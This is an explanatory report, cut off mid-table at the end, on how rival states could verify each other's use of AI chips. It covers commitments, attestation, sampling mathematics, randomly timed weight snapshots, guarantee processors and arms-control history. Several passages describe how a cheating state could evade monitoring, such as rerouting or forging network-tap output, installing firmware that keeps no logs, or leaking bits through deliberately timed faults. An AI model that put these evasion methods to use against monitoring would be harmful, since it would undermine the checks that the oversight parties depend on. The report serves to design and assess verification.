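# Building trust between verifier and prover in international agreements to monitor AI computing

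## What the two sides need to know about each other

Verification of AI computing means checking how a state uses its AI chips, so that a rival can be confident the state is keeping to a limit both have accepted. AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic of machine learning. Developers use them for training, in which a model learns from data, and for inference, in which the trained model answers requests. Much of the thinking about verification comes from nuclear arms control. Many of the proposed devices do not exist yet.

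Suppose two rival states agree to declare every training run that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and to let each other check their data centres. A year later, the first state hands over a list of four runs, and the second wants to know whether there was a fifth. It cannot simply read the disks, because they hold some of its rival's most valuable commercial and military software. The following week, the first state faces the same problem when it checks the second's list.

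### Why the agreement covers computing

Large-scale training depends on hardware that is much harder to hide than data or algorithms. The two states could in principle limit data or algorithms instead, but anyone can copy those in minutes and carry them out of a building. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described a leading training run as hundreds or thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, which leaves a large physical and logistical footprint. The UN's *verification of frontier ai* (2025) adds that only a few companies have this much computing power, and that outsiders can now, or will soon be able to, check how much of it there is, where it is and how its owners divide it between training and inference.

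Inspectors who know that a building is full of chips still can't tell what the chips compute. Shavit pointed out that training a model for public benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Shavit compared this with uranium enrichment, where the same type of centrifuge makes reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how long it runs and how it is configured, and international inspectors have learned to work within that limitation. AI is somewhat harder to verify, because an inspector with the right instrument can measure enriched uranium, whereas a chip that finished a forbidden run last month may look like any other chip unless somebody arranged beforehand to keep a record.

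Monitoring also misses small training runs, and once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore covers only uses that take thousands of AI chips for several months. It separates declared from undeclared computing. For declared uses, the verifier has to check that the models and outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, the verifier has to check that all activity at known data centres is accounted for, and that nobody has a secret data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

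In the case above, the fifth run could have happened in a data centre on the list or in one missing from it. Good records help detect a run in a listed data centre, but finding one in an unlisted data centre requires either spying or counting chips from the factory onwards.

### Prover, Verifier and covert adversary

Researchers call the party whose computing is checked the Prover, and the party that checks it the Verifier. The Verifier may be a rival state, a group of states or an international body. Under a reciprocal agreement, each state is Prover at home and Verifier abroad, so any trick a state could build into the inspection equipment it sends abroad may also be present in the equipment it receives at its own data centres.

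Shavit took a further term from cryptography. A covert adversary is a party that would gain from cheating but will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, applies the same assumption to the Verifier, who would steal secrets if nobody noticed. Cankaya takes the worst case on both sides, in which each government colludes with all of its domestic companies. Cheating then does not pay when

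q × C > G

where q is the chance of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the expected gain. If the gain is worth 10 and exposure costs 100, any detection rate above 10% is enough. The defender of a fortress has to repel every attack. Here the attacker has to stay hidden every time, which makes defence much cheaper.

How much this helps depends on quantities that engineers don't control. C is small if the cheater expects its rival to protest and do nothing. G could be enormous if a secret model brings a lasting military lead. Cankaya notes that a failed check may come from a stray cosmic ray or a software fault, and a cheater who can blame a malfunction has less to fear from discovery. An attacker can also rehearse in private on a replica of the monitoring system, then use only the methods that worked there. The covert-adversary assumption is reasonable for states that want to stay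 in an agreement, but much weaker for a state that is ready to leave.

### What the Verifier fears

The Prover writes the declaration, keeps the logs and owns the machines, so it can describe a weapons project as a shopping assistant, or leave a run off the list and attribute its chip-hours to an unremarkable workload. According to Cankaya's overview, the hardest violation to catch is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, since everything in the declaration except the purpose can be true.

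Finding hidden chips requires a different kind of search, because inspecting declared data centres, however carefully, will not reveal undeclared ones. Shavit warned in 2023 that buyers already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to locate many of them.

Much of the recent work relies on network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a data link without changing it. The Verifier needs to know whether it can trust these taps, because relying on a doctored one leaves it worse off than knowing it has none. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) lists what a dishonest Prover might do: send traffic around a tap, tamper with it before installation, forge or delay its output, or encode messages in the timing and structure of innocent-looking packets.

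### What the Prover fears

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of learned numbers. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. Customers' data passes through the same machines. The Verifier's processors would handle the Prover's records in isolated computers. Even one bit leaked from these computers could answer a yes-or-no question about a secret, and Cankaya's overview treats a leak of even a few bits as potentially serious.

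Monitoring is more sensitive at sites that do military work, even if the content of that work stays hidden. During a crisis, any rival would be interested in a sudden overnight rise in computing load at a site that serves the armed forces.

The Prover also has to consider whether verification equipment could let others shut down its computing. A device placed in a data link to observe it may, with a modest design change, be able to cut the link. If a chip needs a foreign licence to start, a foreign party can stop it from running. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification mechanisms that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

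The Verifier can tolerate much more leakage than the Prover can. A Prover that sneaks a small amount of data past the taps gains little, because a large AI workload may need far more. But the same amount could be enough for a Verifier trying to steal information. Almost anything that shows the Verifier more also gives it more to steal, so the parties have to agree in advance how much it may learn.

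### Commitments, attestation and the root of trust

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its hash, or to construct two files with the same hash. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment. Suppose the Prover sends the Verifier the hash of a training log on 1 March and keeps the log. If somebody changes a line of the log in April and the Verifier asks for a check in June, the log's hash will no longer match the one sent in March. If a record is only "yes" or "no", the Verifier can hash both words and see which one matches, so the Prover adds a long random number to very short records before hashing them.

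*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies this to network traffic. The Verifier picks one hash from the stored pool. The Prover looks up the traffic that the hash covers, which in the paper's example is two prompts and their answers, and sends these to a verification facility. The facility rebuilds the exact stream of 150 Ethernet frames (the units in which the network carried the data), hashes it, and compares the result with the stored hash. After enough successful checks, the Verifier can conclude that the cluster had no spare time or capacity for hidden work.

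A commitment proves only that a record has not changed. If a log was false when it was hashed, its hash will still match later. These designs therefore take their hashes from a tap on the link rather than from the Prover's own description of what it did.

Attestation is a chip's signed statement of which software or firmware it is running. Firmware is the low-level software that controls the hardware. To check that a chip is running the firmware version both sides approved, the Verifier sends it a fresh random number. The chip hashes the firmware it loaded at start-up, uses a secret key stored inside it to sign the hash together with the random number, and returns the result. The random number prevents the Prover from replaying an old answer. Shavit's proposal depends on attestation because it has the chip's own firmware log what the chip does. Some of the technology is already on sale. Nvidia's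 Hopper and Blackwell chips offer confidential computing, a set of hardware protections that uses attestation, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it usable today, at limited scale, for computations of low sensitivity.

Every check then depends on the secret key and the small circuit that checks the firmware, which together form the chip's root of trust. If the manufacturer kept copies of the keys and its home government obtained one, that government could sign "version 7" on behalf of a machine running anything, and every check would pass. The Verifier has this worry if the manufacturer is in the Prover's country, while a Prover whose chips come from the Verifier's country has to worry about what else is in them. Cankaya concludes that rivals should give up on chips that both can trust, and cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering only the chemical doping of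 its silicon, which added no circuitry that a microscope could reveal. Baker and colleagues also count untrusted suppliers among the severe problems, but they think on-chip features could one day leave the smallest margin of error of any method.

### A fleet of 200,000 chips

Cankaya's overview describes an illustrative fleet of 200,000 GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip. Running a small model with 13 billion weights, the fleet serves about 17 billion requests a day, or roughly one per chip every second. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya reduces the fleet's total to about 170 million requests a day.

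Suppose the Prover declares this fleet under the agreement described at the start. The chips that answer requests could also train models. If each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, the whole fleet would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. A cheater would use fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, 5% of the fleet, the same run takes about 290 days, while the other 190,000 keep serving customers. To catch it, the Verifier must account for the fleet's computation to within a few per cent for most of a year, without being allowed to read what is on the machines.

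Nobody can inspect 17 billion requests a day, so the Verifier has to sample them. By Cankaya's figures, if 3,000 randomly chosen requests all pass, the Verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of all requests broke the rules, regardless of the fleet's size. Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the rule. It corresponds to the work of about 200 chips, which would need about 40 years to complete the secret training run. But it is also 17 million requests a day, and far fewer could be enough to defeat a ban on using AI for weapons research. Sampling also misses anything that was never recorded.

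### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI risk, but press accounts of their leaders' September and November meetings mention no agreement to monitor computing, no duty to declare training runs and no inspection of data centres.

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the US and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for the subject. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it was to meet by November. The two sides also agreed on a channel for serious AI incidents, but InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the channel had no starting date and that nobody had specified which incidents would justify its use or what each side would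 share. On 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* still described the details as a matter for the coming days. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reported that Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that day. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. Trump's position on regulation is unclear. At the summit he opposed "any form of globalist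 regulation". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told Fox News afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

An incident channel lets each side decide what to tell the other. Opening data centres to a rival requires much more. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express before the September summit that competition over chips and computing power would keep wider cooperation difficult.

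The equipment is not yet ready to install. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Cankaya wants a system that engineers can fit to existing data centres in weeks or months, but nobody has yet met that design requirement. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could circumvent the technical methods until research advances substantially. They also observe that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to deep cooperation relatively quickly, so political demand for verification could arrive before the equipment is ready.

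## Agreeing what may be learned and what each side fears

Negotiators do not have to wait for finished equipment to decide which facts the two sides should share, and engineers need that decision to design the equipment. Whether a claim can be verified depends on how specific it is. Nobody can verify that a country is "slowing down", but a Verifier may be able to confirm that a named fleet ran no training job above 10²⁶ operations between January and June, apart from four listed jobs. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), but that may not hold for claims this specific.

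### Turning a rule into claims

Baker and colleagues cover any rule that negotiators can restate as a measurable property of models, data or code. Even a vague-sounding rule such as "Stop developing this dangerous model" can be checked by testing for a new model with higher performance and a suspicious training history, which further development would produce. A duty to block harmful requests can be restated in terms of a model's inputs and outputs. A limit on military AI might become a ban on training with weapons data, although small models outside the agreement may be good enough for many narrow military jobs.

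A Verifier can confirm compliance with a technical rule that no longer serves its purpose. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so 10²⁶ operations will produce a more capable model in three years than they do now. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can maintain a fixed limit on capabilities indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while states prepare defences.

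For the fleet of 200,000 chips, their four subgoals become four claims:

- 1.A: The four declared runs happened as described, and so did the fleet's other declared work, including any that has nothing to do with AI.
- 1.B: The four models have the properties that the agreement requires, such as a pass in a safety test.
- 2.A: The fleet's remaining computing time contains no fifth run.
- 2.B: The Prover has no other large collection of chips, either in a secret building or in an unlisted part of a known one.

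If all four claims are true, no large forbidden run took place. A cheater will lie about whichever claim the Verifier checks worst. If the Verifier would catch a false statement 99% of the time on the first three claims but 20% of the time on the last, the agreement gives only about a 20% chance of catching a cheater, and spending more on checking the first three is a waste. A cheater could also split a run, doing 6 × 10²⁵ operations on declared chips and as many again in a hidden data centre, so that neither half crosses the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against this with a buffer, which means setting a lower threshold for each category. With that threshold at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, both halves would count as violations.

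*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper, describes three complementary approaches to checking such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Mechanisms from other literature fit these categories fairly well.

Oversight depends on people and institutions, such as auditors and whistleblowers. The UN brief notes that the EU, the United States and China already have bodies that audit AI developers. It adds that developers must report on their own systems, but warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

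In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Cankaya is less confident that such proofs are ready for AI workloads and treats them as a fallback until they mature.

Infrastructure means equipment in or around the data centre. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, but verifying others requires major investment in new installations.

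Proof suits claim 1.A because there is a specific computation to prove. It can do little to verify claim 2.B, which requires inspectors, informants or spies.

### When no level of openness works

A state that reveals information to show compliance may also expose its weaknesses to a rival. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this problem with one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum level of openness. It must also reveal so little that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

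Leaving out the discount for time, their condition for the minimum is roughly

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λW − k

where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, τ the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded, S the surplus that an agreement creates by avoiding an arms race, W the benefit of being newly armed and k the cost of trying. Take λ = 0.1, W = 100 and k = 1. If the agreement creates a surplus of 20, monitoring must catch at least 39% of attempts. If the surplus is only 10, it must catch 89%. Now suppose that any access good enough to catch more than 60% would also expose the Prover to attack. The first agreement is possible and the second is not, however long the diplomats talk.

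Coe and Vaynman also show that if monitoring revealed nothing except cheating, states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could keep adding access until detection was likely enough. This assumes that enough access can make detection certain, which is doubtful for AI because a chip may keep no trace of the work it did last month.

Iraq shows what happens when the two requirements conflict. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The same office was in charge of concealing the programmes and protecting him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

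A state that runs military software in a data centre could refuse inspectors entry for equally innocent reasons. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, and that inspectors under an AI agreement could do the same. Given what happened in Iraq, that presumption looks safe only if the parties have agreed beforehand which rooms and records an inspector may demand to see.

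The superpowers resolved this problem in their negotiations over intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. In the second round it asked for access to a single missile factory and devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. American officials knew that this system could miss some violations but judged it good enough. Soviet leaders concluded that their military's objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting secrets.

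How serious the conflict is depends on what else the building is used for. A War on the Rocks article of August 2026 points out that one AI cluster may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. A monitor that measures its chips and network could reveal how fast the state can mobilise computing power and where the bottlenecks are. The Prover could move military work to separate buildings, which would make the civilian fleet safer to open. But if the agreement then exempts the military buildings, it leaves a gap in claim 2.A, because the Prover could carry out a fifth run there.

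### Three inspections or seven

In August 1960 the United States suggested 20 on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* records that Moscow withdrew that offer in November 1961, complaining that the West wanted to send "NATO spies". After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December 1962 that he would give up his absolute opposition to inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* puts his maximum at two or three a year. Washington had come down to seven by February 1963, but neither side moved further.

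Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect tests in the air and at sea, but the American government believed that underground tests below five kilotons could go undetected. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued in March 1963 that better seismology had made the demand for inspections look unwarranted. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* shows that Kennedy administration officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. War on the Rocks concludes that the figures of three and seven inspections were both political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept.

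The difference between three and seven inspections mattered little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose seismographs recorded 70 unexplained Soviet tremors a year and one was a bomb. Three random inspections would have had a 4% chance of reaching the right place, and seven would have had a 10% chance. Real inspectors would have done better by starting with the most suspicious tremors.

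In April 1963 the United States and Britain proposed a total of 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from that month. That didn't settle the matter either. The negotiators finally left underground tests out of the treaty, which, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, removed the need for inspections. They reached agreement on 25 July.

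The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s worked in much the same way. They limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyard, but not aircraft or armies. Rivals in AI could likewise limit only what outsiders can see, perhaps the number of large data centres. Such an agreement would not cover what the chips are doing.

### When one improvement makes something else worse

War on the Rocks argues that, for AI, the familiar problems of verification interact, so that progress on one can set back another. Software that is better at spotting a forbidden run is also better at extracting secrets from harmless reports. A series of reported totals, read alongside power use, satellite pictures and job advertisements, might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The Verifier can also store the reports and analyse them again when better software is available.

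In Cankaya's design, the Verifier receives a simple result and can't see the records behind it. Cankaya points out that a dishonest device can still leak one bit by deliberately returning a wrong answer, so the parties need a limit on unexplained faults. Suppose the Verifier gets one result a week and the limit is two faults a year. The device can choose which weeks to use, and there are 1,379 ways to place zero, one or two faults among 52 reports, enough to carry slightly more than 10 bits. With daily reports the Verifier would hear of a violation sooner, but the same two faults could carry 16 bits, a small increase.

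The missile-factory sensor, by contrast, made inspection acceptable by revealing less. Satellites also made agreement easier. Coe and Vaynman argue that talks on freezing strategic weapons failed in 1964, and that the similar SALT I negotiations later succeeded because by then each side could count the other's missiles from space without entering its territory. Better monitoring technology therefore tends to hurt when it increases what the Prover must hand over, and to help when it narrows the question or lets the Verifier observe from outside.

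A War on the Rocks article proposes a design requirement for monitoring equipment called filterability. The equipment should separate the compliance result from everything else, and the Prover should be able to confirm what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed. The article says nobody knows whether this is possible against a hostile state.

### How much detection is enough

Deterrence gives the parties a way to argue about numbers. C is still the cost of exposure and G the gain, but p now stands for the chance of detection, because the sampling formula below needs q for something else. The condition for deterrence is then

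p × C > G, or p > G/C

On the invented figures, if a secret test in 1963 was worth 5% as much to Moscow as the harm it would suffer from exposure, seven inspections would have deterred the test but three would not. At 2%, either number would have been enough, and at 15%, neither would. The disagreement over three or seven inspections was therefore partly about how badly the other side wanted to cheat.

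If the gain exceeds the cost, this condition can't be met even by certain detection. It assumes, however, that the cheater keeps the gain after being caught. If exposure comes early enough to stop the run, the cheater gains G only when it escapes, and cheating does not pay when

p × C > (1 − p) × G, or p > G/(G + C)

If a violator gains 120 by cheating and loses 100 by being caught, early detection deters cheating when the chance of being caught is above 55%, but late detection doesn't deter it at any rate. An agreement about AI therefore needs a deadline for results as well as a detection rate.

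The parties can also change C, the loss a cheater suffers if exposed. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and the loss of shared AI benefits among the possible penalties. A generous agreement also raises C, because the cheater loses more when the agreement collapses.

### How many records to check

Let q be the share of records that break the rules. One random record is clean with probability 1 − q, and n independent records are all clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to p and solving for n gives

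n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

A 95% chance of catching violations that make up 0.1% of records requires checking n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) records, which rounds up to 2,995, hence the figure of 3,000. If the violating share were 0.1% or more, 3,000 checks would all come back clean less than 5% of the time.

| Wanted chance of detection | 1% of records violate | 0.1% violate | 0.01% violate |
|---|---|---|---|
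| 10% | 11 | 106 | 1,054 |
| 50% | 69 | 693 | 6,932 |
| 95% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 99% | 459 | 4,603 | 46,050 |

The formula does not depend on the size of the fleet, so a random sample of a given size is as informative about a large fleet as about a small one. The same formula helps determine how many physical chips to inspect.

The table also shows that deterring a cheater can take far fewer records than reassuring a parliament. A little over 100 records are enough to deter a cheater that would lose ten times as much from being exposed as it would gain from cheating.

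The result depends on several assumptions, including that the records cover all of the fleet's work. A secret training run would never appear in a list of customer requests, so for claim 2.A the Verifier should sample chip-hours (one chip's work during one hour). The 290-day run on 10,000 chips takes up 5% of all chip-hours, so 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. That is one check every five days if the checks are spread over the whole run, or about two a day to catch it within the first month.

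The draw must also be random, and the Prover must commit to its records before it learns which ones the Verifier will request. If the Verifier chose alone, it could request every record from one customer or from one night during a crisis. Instead, each side can commit to a secret number, then both can reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the records. A missing record must count as a failure, because otherwise the Prover could hide damaging records by claiming to have lost them.

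Each check must detect a violation if one is present. If checks detect only half of the violations they examine, 3,000 clean results limit the violating share to 0.2%. Missed violations are a serious weakness for rules about purpose, because a request to design a vaccine may look like a request to design a weapon.

Random sampling is also very unlikely to find a single event. If one request out of 17 billion produced instructions for making a weapon, 3,000 random checks would have about a one in six million chance of finding it. Random checks are suited to violations that require large-scale computing, such as training.

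### A sample disclosure

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo recommends "structured transparency", in which the parties define a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, and withhold weights, customer data and unrelated infrastructure details. For the fleet of 200,000 chips, the agreed list might look like this.

| Fact | Who learns it | Format | How often |
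|---|---|---|---|
| Where the declared chips are | Verifier | Address of each data centre, with the number and type of chips | Every six months and before any move |
| The records exist and nobody has changed them | Verifier, with a copy to the Prover | One hash from each network tap | Every minute, whether the link is busy or idle |
| A large training run is coming | Verifier | Hash of the training plan and the quarter in which the run will start | Before any run above 5 × 10²⁵ operations |
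| A finished model meets the agreed requirements | Verifier and Prover | Hash of the model and the word "pass" or "fail" | Once per model, before its release |
| 3,000 random chip-hours match the declaration and break no rule | Verifier and Prover | The word "pass" or "fail" | Every Monday at noon |
| Which record failed | A joint technical group | Hash of the record | Only after a "fail" |

The first row reveals the most, because an adversary could use the list of addresses to choose targets. But Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and they consider the location of chips less sensitive than how they are used. The tap sends hashes at a fixed rate because a rate that rose with the fleet's workload would reveal that workload. The training notice gives a quarter rather than a date to reveal less about the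 laboratory's schedule.

Weekly results are a compromise. The whole fleet could finish a forbidden run in about two weeks, so a monthly report might come too late. A daily report would give a dishonest device more chances to signal. If the Verifier later wants a separate result for each data centre, the Prover should treat this as a new disclosure and work out what it would reveal when combined with the reports the Verifier has already archived.

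## Deciding whether the AI chips can monitor themselves, and who controls them

Giving a weekly "pass" or "fail" on 3,000 random chip-hours requires a record of what each chip did in each hour. The AI chips themselves are the obvious candidates to keep it, because they already run firmware that could log their activity, and recent models hold a secret key that could sign the log. But whoever writes that firmware controls what the Prover's 200,000 chips report, and may also be able to control whether they run.

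### Snapshots at random times

During a large training run, each chip holds a slice of the model's weights. The slice changes at every step, so a copy of it works as a fingerprint of the run up to that moment. Shavit built the 2023 monitoring design on this fact. It has five steps:

1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes it.
2. The firmware copies the slice of weights into storage that the Prover controls, and computes a hash of it.
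3. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, it signs the hash and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts, and cannot resume work until the server acknowledges receipt.
4. Later, an inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers against a register of who owns which chip, reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering. A Prover that doesn't want inspectors in its building can remove the disks and send the server to a neutral site.
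5. For each hash, the Prover must produce a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate copies of the weights. On computers that both sides trust, checkers rerun parts of the transcript and see whether it leads to the logged slice.

Snapshots have to be taken at random times because a Prover that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. Shavit assumes each chip saves a snapshot about every ten days. More frequent snapshots would slow training, since thousands of synchronised chips may have to wait while one of them is frozen.

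The fifth step is the least developed. A cheating Prover would try to invent a harmless transcript that ends in the right weights, and nobody has proved that this is hard. Researchers have already fooled an earlier method of the same kind. Forgery would be harder if the Prover committed to its data before the run started. But developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, and its data does not exist until the model generates it.

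AI chips also do work such as climate modelling, which produces no model weights. Until someone can reliably tell such work from training, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging. The Verifier could then check only the remaining chips for forbidden training runs, and a Prover planning such a run would put it on the exempt ones.

### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's formula gives the number of chips, s, that inspectors must examine in each monitoring period:

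s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × Tₘ / T

Here p is the desired chance of detection, H is the number of operations in the forbidden run, a is the number of operations one chip performs per day, T is the length of the run in days, C is the number of chips the Prover owns, f is the number of snapshots per chip per day, and Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period in days.

Most of this is the sampling formula from the previous section. H / aT is the number of chips the run needs, and dividing by C gives their share of the fleet. The last bracket is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the period.

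In one of Shavit's examples, a Prover has 100,000 chips and carries out a run of about 10²⁵ operations. Spread over a year, the run needs 314 of Nvidia's H100 chips working at full speed, or 0.3% of the fleet. In any 30 days, 95% of those chips will have saved a snapshot. To have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors must examine 771 chips a year, about 63 a month.

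Unlike the number of samples in the previous section, the number of inspections needed grows with the fleet, because a run of fixed size is a smaller share of a larger fleet. A fleet of 1,000 chips requires 7 inspections a year, and one of 10 million requires 77,200.

A snapshot is incriminating only if the chip took it after the run passed the limit, because a Prover caught earlier could say that it was about to stop. Shavit therefore promises to catch runs of twice the limit. The sample disclosure sets a lower threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a secret run of 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 of the fleet's 200,000 chips would pass it with about 145 days left. Examining 62 random chips during those days gives a 95% chance of catching the run. The earlier calculation gave 59 chip-hours, and the extra three allow for chips that happened to save nothing. This rate is about three inspections a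 week throughout the year.

Inspecting a single Prover isn't always enough. A government could order ten companies to contribute a few chips each to one run, too few from any one company to be noticed. Shavit proposes treating all the chips in the world as one fleet. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

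The world now has more chips than that. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million by the research institute Epoch AI. If those chips were equally fast, Shavit's method would need about 470 inspectors, or 47 if the limit were 10²⁶ operations. A shortage of inspectors is therefore unlikely to prevent such a system.

### The author of the firmware

All these numbers hold only if the firmware takes the snapshots. AI chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so the manufacturer decides which firmware they can run. Shavit concedes in a footnote that the chipmaker and the Prover may collude to produce firmware with a hidden way to turn off logging. Attestation would not expose this, because the chip would correctly report that it was running the approved version. The danger is greatest when the chipmaker and the Prover are in the same country,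 as with an American fleet of Nvidia chips or a Chinese fleet of Huawei chips.

The manufacturer has already signed firmware versions that keep no log, so a Prover could escape monitoring by reinstalling one of them. It might also put off installing the new version until just before an inspection. To prevent both, the chips would have to reject old versions and regularly report which version they are running.

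### A second processor beside each chip

One way to make the monitoring independent of the chipmaker's firmware is to move it to a separate processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design, FlexHEG, developed for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, sits in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", and everything entering or leaving the chip must pass through that processor. The guarantee processor can encrypt and sign data. Guarantee processors on different chips could also combine their counts of operations to certify that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, without giving the exact figure. The processor's design would be open source, so both sides could study it.

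If somebody tries to open the enclosure, sensors wipe the secret keys and can optionally destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The sensors are separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set them off remotely, which matters to a Prover that fears losing its computing in a crisis.

FlexHEG could be used in two ways, neither of which can detect intentions. In the first, the guarantee processor only measures and certifies. The chip's owner knows what is being proved and can refuse, although refusing will look suspicious. In the second, the processor enforces rules, for example by stopping a training run that has passed the limit without a safety test. Measurement only requires that tampering leave visible traces. For enforcement, the enclosure must disable the chip before an attacker gets through, because traces will not deter a state that has decided to break the agreement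 openly.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a trusted processor next to the chip would be much easier to build than a trusted AI chip, but monitoring built into the chip itself would probably be more secure in the long run. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that a manufacturer would need one to four years to redesign its chips for built-in monitoring, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stopped mattering for the most advanced models. If the work began in January 2027, both stages would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034.

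Engineers could add a separate processor sooner, perhaps by replacing the card that connects each server to the network. This suits an agreement in which one country cannot buy the newest chips and has to keep using its existing ones. But an attacker may find it easier to disconnect a part added later.

### Who signs a change of rules

Rules for AI chips go out of date quickly and firmware has bugs, so FlexHEG devices need updates. The most political decision in the design is who can approve updates. Each device would hold the public keys of the approving parties and refuse any update without the right signatures.

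*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares several arrangements. The following table shows the main ones, using a group of five states to illustrate a quorum.

| Who must sign | Which rules can pass | What one state can do alone | If one state's key is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Any that it wants | Change the rules or let the chips stop | No more updates, and chips that need them stop |
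| All five states | Those that the least worried state accepts | Block every change | The rules can never change again |
| Any four of the five | Those that four accept | Neither impose nor block a change | The other four can carry on, but only if they all agree |

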